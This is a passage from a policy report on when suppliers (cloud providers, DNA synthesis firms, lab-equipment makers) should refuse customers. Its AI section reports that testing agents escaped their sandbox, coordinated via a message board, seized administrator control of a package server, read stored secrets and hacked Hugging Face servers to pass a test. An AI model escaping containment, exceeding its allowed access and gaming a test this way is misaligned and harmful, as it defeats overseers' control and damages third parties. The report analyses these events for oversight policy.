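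How a provider should respond depends on these odds. A provider that acts on the first check alone stops about 2.7 innocent customers for every violator. That is worthwhile only if the good from stopping a violator is at least 2.7 times the harm from stopping an innocent customer. With an independent review, the number of innocent customers stopped per violator falls to about 0.15. Delaying one workload for a few days might be justified after the first check, but cutting off a customer probably would not be, because it could set a developer back by months. Heim and colleagues list several milder measures, including slowing access, providing fewer chips, and halting only the suspicious workload.

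The numbers are invented, and 90% is optimistic, since the provider would have to detect most violations of its safety terms. A provider who sees only chips, hours and traffic could not detect skipped safety tests nearly that often.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, working as autonomous agents, could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards and confined the agents to a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find material that would help them pass the test. About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

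OpenAI's August 2026 technical report shows that the company had several warnings. By May 26 agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, the program OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. Around that time an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but the staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. On July 5 staff discovered that someone, in fact the agents, had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory, and they took it offline. The cyber tests resumed two days later. Agents were back on the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20 and told the public the next day.

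The table applies the five triggers to these events, as things stood in early December 2026.

| Trigger | Was it met? | When could a supplier first have relied on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal violation found by an authority | No, although California has sued | Not yet |
| Breach of the supplier's terms | Probably, if the terms forbid attacks on other systems | July 21 |
| Breach of the developer's own safety policy | Disputed | No agreed date |
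| Serious incident | Yes | July 21 |
| Outside judgement of recklessness | Partly, but mostly about the whole industry | September 4 |

The serious incident is the clearest case, because OpenAI confirmed it. It would still have been an awkward reason to refuse OpenAI alone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A supplier that applied this trigger evenly would have had to refuse three of the leading developers. Definitions of a serious incident also differ. Mission Local reports that a California emergency-services official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

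The legal trigger would have been useless for prevention, because a supplier that insisted on a court's finding would still have been waiting more than four months after the Hugging Face attack. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California's later did the same, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). California sued on November 16. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack one of 80 known incidents. The case rests on public nuisance and unfair competition law, and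 Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

Cloud contracts commonly forbid customers to use the service to break into other people's systems, so OpenAI probably breached its supplier's terms. It could argue that it never intended the attack, but whether that defence worked would depend on whether the contract makes customers responsible for whatever their agents do. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its own safety promises, which Bonta calls deceptive, because a sandbox's failure does not prove that OpenAI broke a promise to use one. The June 27 decision to let the test continue is better evidence of carelessness, and OpenAI admits that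 some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Outsiders judged the incident harshly, but they mostly criticised the whole industry. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that three state lawmakers called the agents' behaviour "alarming" and asked all the leading companies for a safety pact. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that the campaign group Public Citizen and others sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. The closest thing to an expert verdict on OpenAI is a 91-page analysis by two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13 (Fortune, 2026). That period excludes the warnings of May 26, June 27 and July 5, which bear most directly on whether the company was reckless.

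### What the suppliers could have known

Before July 21, OpenAI's suppliers could have known very little about the attack, and a chip seller would have noticed nothing. A KYC check would only have confirmed that the customer was OpenAI. The cloud provider's records would have shown an AI developer running AI models. Requiring proof of safety testing would not have helped, because the attack grew out of a safety test. The agents often used OpenAI's own software and credentials, so the provider would have struggled to tell their activity from an engineer's. Perhaps the most visible sign came on July 19, when agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems and opened a possible route into those systems from the internet. OpenAI's own monitoring had already raised an alert that day.

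Smaller suppliers each saw only part of what happened. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, learned of one security flaw from OpenAI on July 6, but companies routinely report such flaws and need not explain how they found them. The cloud company Modal hosted another customer's application, which the agents hijacked on July 9. Modal's own platform remained secure, and its customer records would probably not have pointed to OpenAI.

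Hugging Face had the best clues, because OpenAI was one of its customers and Hugging Face's investigation found the address of an OpenAI system. According to KQED, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the connection emerged when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. Until then OpenAI had not known that it was responsible, so a supplier could hardly have acted on that fact.

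Suppliers can reduce this kind of risk without judging the customer. In SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon, says that security boundaries must be in the infrastructure, where an agent cannot override them. A cloud provider could sell sandboxes built this way to all developers, however careful they are.

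A supplier's contracts could also require customers to promptly report any agent that gets past the controls meant to contain it. The supplier could then treat a failure to report as a breach of contract, without having to prove recklessness. If OpenAI had accepted such a term, it would have had to report the events of May 26 six weeks before the attack, and the supplier could have asked it to halt the tests. But the customer would still have to recognise what had happened. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the significance of the agents' messages to one another in early July, although one of the company's teams had seen the message board in May.

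## How DNA synthesis companies screen and refuse orders

Some DNA synthesis companies began checking orders for dangerous sequences in the early 2000s, years before any government asked them to. This is the longest-running case of suppliers refusing orders on safety grounds. It is also a favourable case for supplier enforcement, because customers must tell the supplier exactly what DNA to make.

### From order to shipment

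Kane and Parker (2024), in *Screening State of Play*, interviewed DNA providers and related companies about their procedures. Most of them took broadly the same steps:

1. The provider verifies who the customer is and whether it belongs to an organisation with a legitimate use for synthetic DNA. Some providers do this before they accept any order.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", such as genes from dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins. It flags the order if the closest match is one of these.
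3. A human reviewer examines the flagged order.
4. The provider asks the customer what the DNA is for and whether it has suitable safety procedures, and obtains an export licence if the order needs one.
5. The provider ships the order or refuses it. If the order looks suspicious, it can also report the customer, which in the United States means telling the FBI.

A flagged order seldom means somebody is planning an attack. Many flagged sequences need only an export licence. A laboratory working on an anthrax vaccine would probably trigger a flag if it ordered a gene from the anthrax bacterium, and would get the DNA after explaining why it needed it. Few providers had ever reported an order to the authorities, and those few had done so only once or twice.

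None of the providers that Kane and Parker interviewed kept a list of approved customers who could order any sequence. However, one provider skipped the follow-up questions when a customer reordered a sequence it had already cleared for that customer.

The comparison in step 2 becomes harder as sequences get shorter. Harmless organisms share many short stretches of DNA with dangerous ones, so screening shorter pieces catches more dangerous fragments but also produces more false alarms, each of which a person has to review. For a long time, the industry's usual minimum length for screening was 200 bases.

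### The consortium and its protocol

In 2002 scientists in New York showed that they could make poliovirus without starting from a live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the industry's response. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a 78-base piece of the smallpox genome and gave a house in London as the delivery address. The piece posed almost no danger, since the whole genome has about 185,000 bases, but the story embarrassed an industry in which many companies screened inconsistently or not at all.

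Providers also feared badly written laws. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law covered any virus that shared more than 85% of the smallpox virus's gene sequence, which arguably included the virus in the smallpox vaccine. A provider that filled an order for vaccine research could therefore have unwittingly helped commit a felony.

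Seven companies formed a consortium in 2006, partly to lobby for better rules, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Two rival codes followed in 2009. An association founded by five German firms wanted human experts to examine doubtful matches between orders and dangerous sequences. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed comparing orders automatically with a list of dangerous sequences, without human analysis, which would have been faster and cheaper. Critics objected that many companies already did better than this, and the two manufacturers withdrew the plan within months. In November 2009 they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and IDT in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which published the Harmonized Screening Protocol. Criticism had overcome the commercial pressure for a weaker standard, but a company with no reputation to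 protect might have ignored it.

Under the protocol, members compare orders with a shared database of regulated pathogens. According to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, they supply genes from those pathogens only to genuine government laboratories, universities, non-profit research institutions and industrial laboratories doing legitimate research. They keep records for eight years. A new member must run a set of test sequences through its system, but Kane and Parker found that the consortium required no tests after that. Each member still decides for itself which orders to fill, which matters because competition law restricts agreements among competitors about whom to refuse.

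The protocol binds only companies that choose to join. By the consortium's own estimate, its members have about 80% of the global market. Two large Chinese providers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, take part although China has no national screening policy. Market share is a poor measure of safety here, because a customer who wants something dangerous needs only one willing company outside the consortium.

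### How well screening works

Kane and Parker contacted 56 organisations in late 2023, and 18 answered their questions. Of these, 14 were consortium members and one was the consortium itself. Members often screened more strictly than the protocol required. Only six still used the 200-base minimum, and the others screened shorter pieces or everything. But three of the seven companies that made oligonucleotides (short single strands of DNA or RNA) did not screen them.

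Only seven providers regularly or occasionally tested whether their screening worked. Several others said that human review of flagged orders would reveal any errors, but such a review can catch only false alarms, not dangerous orders that the software failed to flag. Only seven respondents knew they could report an order to the FBI, and only four of those were sure that company policy called for it. Kane and Parker suspect that companies with poor procedures avoided the interviews, so practice across the industry was probably worse.

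In a test reported in 2024, researchers at MIT, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, ordered fragments of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic from 38 providers, and 36 shipped them. Turning the fragments into a virus would have taken considerable skill. The researchers had also disguised the orders, so the test is weak evidence of how providers treat undisguised ones. But a malicious customer would presumably disguise an order too, and nearly every provider failed to catch these.

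Screening software also has to keep up with new design methods. In October 2025 *Science* published a study, led by Microsoft researchers, of whether AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software no longer recognised their genes. The researchers generated tens of thousands of variants of 72 proteins on a computer and ran the corresponding sequences through several screening programs, which missed many of them. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the study did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and that screening companies had shipped fixes before the study was published. After the fixes, the programs caught an average of about 97% of the variants most likely to work like the original proteins.

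The 1918 test and the *Science* study exposed different weaknesses. Better software largely fixed the one found in the *Science* study, because a few developers supply many providers and those developers cooperated with the researchers. Fixing the weakness found in the 1918 test would have required each provider to improve its own procedures, and nobody had the authority to make them do so.

Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA security, acknowledges in Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that screening gene-length orders is insufficient on its own, because there are new ways of assembling genomes from short pieces. The admission carries some weight because Sentinel Bio has championed screening for years. It adds that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further fixes. Sentinel Bio remains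 optimistic about screening but says it would give it lower priority if it became less robust.

### Why careful companies are at a disadvantage

Most of the established consortium members that Kane and Parker interviewed said screening had a noticeable cost, although many thought it reasonable. Staff time was the largest part for several, and seven organisations passed at least some of their costs on to customers.

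The cost of reviewing flagged orders can grow as a share of revenue. A hypothetical provider fills 1,000 orders a day at $100 each. Its software flags 2% of them, and each flagged order takes an hour of expert time that costs $100. Review then costs $2,000 a day, or 2% of revenue. If competition halves the price of DNA, the same review costs 4% of revenue. If the provider also screens shorter pieces and the number of flags doubles, review costs 8%. A competitor that does not screen can charge that much less and ship sooner.

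A competitor can also claim to screen orders. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, point out that there was no agreed way to verify such claims. Laboratories that wanted to reward careful suppliers therefore had trouble identifying them, and those suppliers gained little from screening well.

Voluntary membership cannot solve this, because the companies that most need to change have the least reason to join. Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 show how much the remaining companies matter. It wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80% of companies screen and that their screening works nine times in ten. A dangerous order sent to a random company would then meet a refusal 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). If each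 company decides independently, the chance that at least one of several companies will ship is

chance of success = 1 − 0.72ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of companies the customer tries. It is 28% for one company, 63% for three and 81% for five.

A refusal is much more effective if other providers hear about it. The consortium has a channel for members to warn one another about suspicious orders and people, but members are not required to use it, and only one of Kane and Parker's interviewees mentioned it unprompted. Monrad and colleagues regard passing warnings to law enforcement as an increasingly important complement to refusals. An investigation can stop the customer from buying anywhere, including from companies that would have filled the order.

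Many careful companies have asked for regulation because of these economics. In June 2026, American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers also have a commercial interest in such a law, because they already pay for screening and it would make their cheaper competitors pay too.

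### Four proposed remedies

Beal and Alexanian mainly propose an enforceable standard for which sequences providers must treat as dangerous. Without one, a provider loses customers who think it too cautious and risks penalties if a regulator later decides it was too permissive. They lead the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a group of providers, software developers, officials and scientists that sorts sequences into those to flag, those to let through and those in dispute. In earlier work on test sequences, experts agreed on whether 76.4% were benign or potentially dangerous, disagreed about 5.1%, and knew too little to classify the remaining 18.5%.

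The disputed category is useful because it lets a regulator test providers only on sequences that experts agree about. A provider that handles those correctly has some protection if someone later questions its judgement on a disputed one. This would amount to a safe harbour, where a company that follows the rule avoids penalties. But providers would have little incentive to be careful with the disputed sequences, which make up nearly a quarter of the total, although Beal and Alexanian do not expect the risks there to be particularly high.

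Certification would let customers see which providers meet the standard. An independent body would test a provider's screening software, and later its whole procedure, including customer checks, and publish the names of those that passed. This would help a university that wants a responsible provider, but a malicious customer could still choose an uncertified one unless the law or large buyers eventually drove uncertified providers out of the market.

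Liability rules would make a provider pay for harm if it shipped dangerous DNA without reasonable checks. Epstein and colleagues note that the cost of checking customers could offset the potential liability of selling to one with bad intentions. Liability is probably a weak incentive in the worst cases, because a pandemic could do far more damage than any provider could pay for, and investigators might never establish where the DNA came from. Liability would work better with an enforceable standard, because a court would then know what checks to expect.

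A purchase condition requires researchers who take public money to buy only from suppliers that screen. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, even foreign ones that a domestic regulator could not easily reach. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues for applying the condition to entire institutions and to all federal research funding related to DNA synthesis, so that suppliers adopt screening faster. The condition does not affect suppliers that sell only to privately funded customers.

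All four remedies would hinder honest research somewhat. A false alarm can delay an experiment, and a broad definition of dangerous sequences can obstruct work on vaccines, as the 2004 smallpox law threatened to do. Beal and Alexanian want industry to lead partly because they expect security officials to be better at adding sequences to a list than at declaring them safe. But companies save money each time they declare a sequence safe, so they are biased too. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than small ones, and Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that regulation could entrench the large companies. They suggest a competitive market in screening services, so that small providers don't have to build their own systems.

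These objections are reasons for narrow lists, quick reviews and a way for researchers to challenge a refusal. They are weaker reasons not to screen at all, since the companies that hold most of the market already screen orders and their customers still get their DNA.

### The law at the end of 2026

The United States issued only voluntary guidance until April 2024, when the Biden administration published a framework that made screening a condition of federal research funding. Researchers would have to buy from providers that attested to their own compliance, and 19 organisations publicly attested. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two planned stages. From April 2025 providers would screen sequences of at least 200 bases. From October 2026 the minimum would fall to 50 bases, and providers would also have to detect short pieces that could form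 a longer dangerous sequence.

President Trump interrupted this schedule on May 5, 2025, when he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and add ways to enforce it. The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, did not appear until November 5, 2026, so for 18 months providers did not know what the government would require of them.

The new policy is considerably stricter, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 bases or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep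 records for at least eight years. NIST will test both software and suppliers with simulated attacks, so suppliers can no longer just attest to their own compliance. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy's greatest weakness is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, which carry out an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens. A supplier with both public and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but it doesn't have to. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further criticisms from scientists who spoke to *Science*. Esvelt objects that the 50-base minimum leaves shorter pieces unscreened and expects a heavy new workload for biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford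 University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much so quickly. A later president could also revoke the policy, as Trump revoked the order behind the previous policy.

Congress could remedy much of this. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, which would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers, regardless of who funds their customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the bill would also establish audits and adversarial testing. Fleetwood's *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, which is hostile to the bill, gives the maximum penalties as $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. The House also has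 a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI is already urging the next Congress to enact a combined version.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen orders. The United Kingdom has had detailed screening guidance since October 2024 but does not enforce it.

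| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who would have to comply | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Issued; full effect in October 2027 | Federally funded researchers and the suppliers they use | Loss of funding, and up to five years' ineligibility |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Pending | Gene synthesis providers, whoever funds the customer | Fines of up to $750,000 |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 | Businesses making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU | Fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue |
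| UK screening guidance | Published in 2024 | Nobody; compliance is voluntary | None |

American customers make roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so American rules could have effects well beyond the United States. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a requirement covering all American buyers could plausibly reduce risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to screen in order to sell there. The November policy will have a smaller effect because it covers only federally funded buyers.

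### What carries over to AI

DNA synthesis companies can screen orders because they can inspect the sequence before they ship it. A chip seller has nothing comparable to inspect, and a cloud provider normally cannot see its customer's code and data. DNA screening also has a database of dangerous sequences, and experts could classify about three-quarters of the test sequences as benign or dangerous. Nobody has a comparable list of dangerous AI training runs.

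DNA providers also have a narrower task than a supplier who wants to discipline AI developers, because they decide only whether a particular customer should have a particular sequence. Screening was never meant to judge a laboratory's general conduct, so one with careless safety practices can keep buying harmless DNA indefinitely. The DNA case therefore supports refusing specific orders much more than it supports cutting off irresponsible customers.

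The methods of checking suppliers transfer more easily. Testers could pose as suspicious customers of a cloud provider to see whether its know-your-customer checks work, as the MIT researchers did with DNA providers. A government could rent computing only from providers that pass such tests. The DNA industry's experience suggests doing this early, since 36 of 38 providers shipped the influenza fragments after the industry had been screening orders for about twenty years.

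## Makers of laboratory equipment and contract laboratories

A company that sells a centrifuge learns almost nothing about what the customer will spin in it, whereas a DNA provider sees the sequence it has to make. Most equipment makers would therefore need some other reason to refuse a customer, such as the customer's record or identity, and only some could do the customer much harm by refusing.

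### Sorting the suppliers

| Supplier | How easily the customer could replace it | What it could withhold after the first sale |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of general equipment, such as centrifuges and thermal cyclers (machines that copy DNA by heating and cooling it) | Easily, from other makers or second-hand dealers | Very little |
| Makers of specialised machines, such as sequencers, high-end cell sorters and benchtop synthesizers | With difficulty, because few companies make them | Repairs, parts and software updates |
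| Makers of consumables designed for one machine | With difficulty, unless another company copies them | Every later delivery |
| Contract laboratories | Easily for routine work, less so for dangerous organisms | The rest of the experiment and its results |

If a centrifuge maker refused to sell to a careless laboratory, the laboratory would be delayed only by the time it takes to order from a competitor. Refusals look more promising for specialised machines. Fortune (2019) described the makers of DNA sequencers as mostly American, with a couple from Europe and one notable newcomer, the Chinese company BGI. But a customer in China who was refused by the foreign makers may still be able to buy from BGI.

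An equipment maker's leverage over a laboratory after a sale matters more than the sale. Unlike an AI chip, a sequencer uses up chemical reagents in every run, and its owner often has to buy them from the company that made the machine. Suppose a laboratory keeps three months' supply and would need nine months to install another maker's machine and adapt its methods. If the first maker stopped deliveries, the laboratory would be unable to sequence for six months. It could protect itself by stockpiling, but many reagents expire.

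Software gives the maker a second form of leverage over customers. A machine that needs regular updates, or permission from the maker's server before each run, can stop working soon after the maker refuses to provide them. Most laboratories would be reluctant to buy such a machine because a billing dispute or network failure could also stop legitimate work.

### Laboratories that work for remote clients

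A contract laboratory knows more about its customer's work than any equipment maker does, because the client has to say what it wants done and often sends the samples. Some are largely automated. Emerald Cloud Lab in California, for example, lets clients specify experiments online and runs them on its own instruments. Such a laboratory can ask questions before it starts and stop between steps. Its refusal may also deprive an unskilled client of expertise, which is harder to find elsewhere than equipment that can be bought second-hand.

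A client can hide its purpose by dividing a project among several laboratories, each of which sees only a harmless part. Clients also expect confidentiality, so a laboratory that became suspicious might hesitate to warn the others.

Contract laboratories can also weaken the checks on synthetic DNA. If a laboratory orders DNA for a client, the DNA provider may see only the laboratory's name. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) notes that such intermediaries may not want to reveal their clients. US guidance from 2023 gives intermediaries the same screening responsibilities as DNA providers and asks them to record who receives the product. Rose and colleagues also suggest that DNA providers require a second person, ideally the customer's biosafety officer, to approve flagged orders. A contract laboratory could ask its clients for the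 same approval before handling a dangerous organism.

### Putting the checks inside a benchtop synthesizer

A laboratory with a benchtop synthesizer does not need to order sequences from a supplier, so the manufacturer would have to build the machine to block dangerous ones. Rose and colleagues propose that the machine check each sequence against known dangerous sequences before making it, using either its own software or a secure remote service. The machine should not make any sequence if it detects tampering. The manufacturer would also need to update the screening software as scientists identify new hazards, and submit to regular security audits.

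Rose and colleagues want screening to work even when the machine has no internet connection, but they also say that sensitive lists of dangerous sequences should not be stored on hardware the user can open. These goals conflict because an offline machine can check only against what it contains. As a compromise, the machine could store the sequences of well-known pathogens, which are already public, and a remote server could hold the unpublished ones. The machine could then refuse longer sequences until it reconnected.

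Manufacturers would also have to know who uses the machine. Rose and colleagues recommend that each user have a personal login that expires after every session, and that manufacturers sell reagents only to registered users. Reagent sales matter because owners can resell machines. Telesis, which makes benchtop machines for assembling DNA, has reported indirect sales to embargoed countries. A buyer who got a machine indirectly would still need reagents, many of which only the manufacturer sells. A registered laboratory could get around this control by buying extra reagents and passing them on, although the manufacturer might notice an unexplained rise in its orders.

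Hoffmann and colleagues report interest in also requiring machines to log what they make. A log could help investigators after an attack, but it would also record a company's unpublished designs. The US policy of November 2026 binds only federally funded buyers, so a privately funded laboratory can still buy from a manufacturer with weaker checks.

### Thermo Fisher in Xinjiang and Tibet

The clearest case of a laboratory supplier cutting off a customer involved police surveillance. Thermo Fisher Scientific, an American company, sold equipment and kits for identifying people from their DNA to police in China. Reports emerged that the authorities in Xinjiang were taking genetic samples and other biometric records from millions of Uyghurs, many of whom said they could not refuse.

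When a non-governmental organisation confronted Thermo Fisher, the company replied that it could not monitor the use of everything it made, according to Fortune. Senator Marco Rubio then pushed for a crackdown on the use of American technology in Chinese abuses. In February 2019 Thermo Fisher said it would stop selling and servicing sequencers in Xinjiang, as *US company to stop sales of genetic tech in Xinjiang* (2019) reported. Ending service mattered because the police already owned some of the machines. The company acted under political pressure but before it was required to, as the US government restricted sales to most of Xinjiang's police agencies only later that year.

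Police in Xinjiang kept buying Thermo Fisher equipment after the cut-off. The New York Times' *China Still Buys American DNA Equipment for Xinjiang Despite Blocks* (2021) found that Chinese firms sold at least $521,165 of it to eight police agencies in the region between May 2019 and June 2021. The documents did not show how those firms got the equipment. Thermo Fisher said that its authorised distributors had agreed to a process meant to prevent such sales, and that neither the sellers nor the buyers were in its system. Yves Moreau, a professor at the University of Leuven, had found several of the contracts by searching Chinese bidding websites, and asked why the company had not found them first. The sales come to about $250,000 a year, but without a figure for earlier spending we cannot tell how much the cut-off reduced supply.

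The Intercept's *Tibetan Police Bought Thermo Fisher DNA Equipment, Chinese Government Documents Show* (2022) reported that Tibetan police had agreed in August 2022 to buy more than $160,000 worth of DNA kits and replacement parts for sequencers through a Chinese broker. It also cites an estimate by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, that the authorities had taken DNA from 919,000 to 1.2 million Tibetans since 2016, or between a quarter and a third of the region's population.

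Pressure came from several directions:

- In December 2022 the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (2022) wrote to the company that the continuing purchases in Xinjiang strongly suggested its safeguards were insufficient.
- Students for a Free Tibet, the International Campaign for Tibet and Human Rights Watch called on it to end the sales.
- A shareholder, Azzad Asset Management, offered its seat at the annual meeting in May 2023 to a Tibetan activist. Technical problems kept activists out of the meeting, which lasted 13 minutes, according to The China Project's *Activists demand answers from U.S. company that sold DNA kits to Tibet* (2023).

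In January 2023, Thermo Fisher told lawmakers it was confident that the Tibetan police used its products for casework and forensics. In the middle of that year it decided to stop selling human identification products in Tibet, as Axios' *Thermo Fisher halts DNA collection kit sales in Tibet* (2024) revealed the following January. The International Campaign for Tibet's *US company halts DNA collection kit sales in Tibetan region* reports that the company promised in a letter to shareholders to end indirect sales as well as direct ones. Thermo Fisher never said publicly that the police had misused its products. It attributed the decision to "a number of factors" and maintained that its sales had been consistent with routine forensic work. This case suggests that a supplier can cut off a customer without resolving the dispute over what the customer did, which makes refusal easier but leaves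 no clear standard for the next case.

Critics wanted the company to go further. Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired a House committee on China, demanded that it stop selling DNA collection kits throughout the country, according to Fortune's *A US biotech company has halted sales of DNA kits in Tibet* (2024). Wang and Moreau (2024) argued in *US company must stop supplying China's regime DNA surveillance tech* that mass DNA surveillance extended beyond the two regions. Qinghai province, for example, lies outside the Tibet Autonomous Region, so a regional halt does not cover it, but much of its population is Tibetan, and Human Rights Watch found that police there had taken blood from boys.

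In September 2025 the Associated Press's *Detailed findings from AP investigation* reported that Thermo Fisher still promoted its kits to police elsewhere in China. Until reporters contacted the company that August, its website described the kits as designed for a Chinese population that included Uyghurs and Tibetans. Thermo Fisher replied that its kits cannot distinguish ethnic groups. According to the Associated Press, sales ended in 2021 in Xinjiang and in 2024 in Tibet, later than the company says they did.

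The authorities may also have a domestic supplier. In October 2026 the United States banned imports from BGI Genomics, MGI Tech and Shenzhen BGI Technology. According to The Straits Times' *US bans imports from 3 Chinese genomics companies*, the Department of Homeland Security says that MGI provides equipment and support for government genetic testing in Xinjiang. MGI rejects the allegations. If the department is right, even a complete refusal by Thermo Fisher would not have stopped the testing, but it would have ended the company's own part in it, which can be a sufficient reason to refuse.

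### Export controls on equipment

Governments can at least bind all the suppliers in their own countries. The Australia Group is an informal arrangement among more than 40 governments and the European Union, whose members agree to require export licences for a common list of goods that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The biological equipment includes large fermenters, some freeze dryers, and automated machines that can make continuous DNA of more than 1,500 bases. Hoffmann and colleagues expected benchtop technology to make DNA of roughly 300 bases, well below that threshold, so the controls probably don't cover many benchtop synthesizers. China is not a member, so it has not committed to denying buyers whom the members refuse.

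The United States went further on its own in January 2025. In *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted certain flow cytometers and mass spectrometers. Flow cytometers measure several features of individual cells, and some also sort the cells. The restrictions cover flow cytometers designed for spectral analysis, which reads a wide range of the light each cell gives off, and those with at least 26 detectors or channels. They also cover mass spectrometers specially designed to analyse whole proteins.

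BIS mainly feared that rival countries could use the large, high-quality biological datasets these machines produce to train AI for military purposes, possibly including biological weapons. BIS will normally deny licences for exports to China. It exempted machines that US regulators have cleared as medical devices, and expected to handle about 1,170 more licences a year.

The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) objected that Chinese buyers already had alternatives. Two Chinese companies advertised spectral cytometers, one with 64 channels and the other with 38. Competitors that made mass spectrometers in Singapore, Britain and the European Union did not need American licences. In the council's survey, 43% of member companies said US export controls had affected them, and 48% of those had lost sales to Chinese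 competitors. That is about a fifth of the companies surveyed, though the figure covers every kind of export control.

The council's objection is serious, because a control on machines that buyers can get elsewhere mostly shifts sales to other suppliers. However, the council represents companies that want to keep selling, and a channel count does not prove that a Chinese machine measures as well as an American one. The council also asked BIS to confirm that the rule did not restrict servicing and upgrades, warning that customers would otherwise doubt the reliability of American suppliers. A maker's control over servicing and upgrades gives it leverage after a sale, but also gives foreign buyers a reason to avoid that maker.

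China has shown that a buyer's government can retaliate against a supplier. In February 2025 it put Illumina, an American maker of sequencers, on its list of unreliable entities. On March 4 it banned imports of the company's sequencers, minutes after an additional 10% US tariff on Chinese goods took effect. MedTech Dive reports that China agreed to lift the ban in November, a week after the two countries reached a trade truce. According to Illumina (2025), the company stayed on the list, so Chinese customers still needed government approval to buy its instruments.

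Illumina had not refused any customers, but it lost sales because of a tariff it did not set. The ban probably did China less harm because Chinese companies also make sequencers. An American supplier that cut off Chinese customers on ethical grounds could expect at least as much risk to its other business in China. This may help explain why Thermo Fisher confined its refusals to two regions.

### Mirror life, before anyone can make it

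Most of these controls cover things customers can already do. Suppliers could act much earlier on mirror life. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from one form of amino acid and its DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

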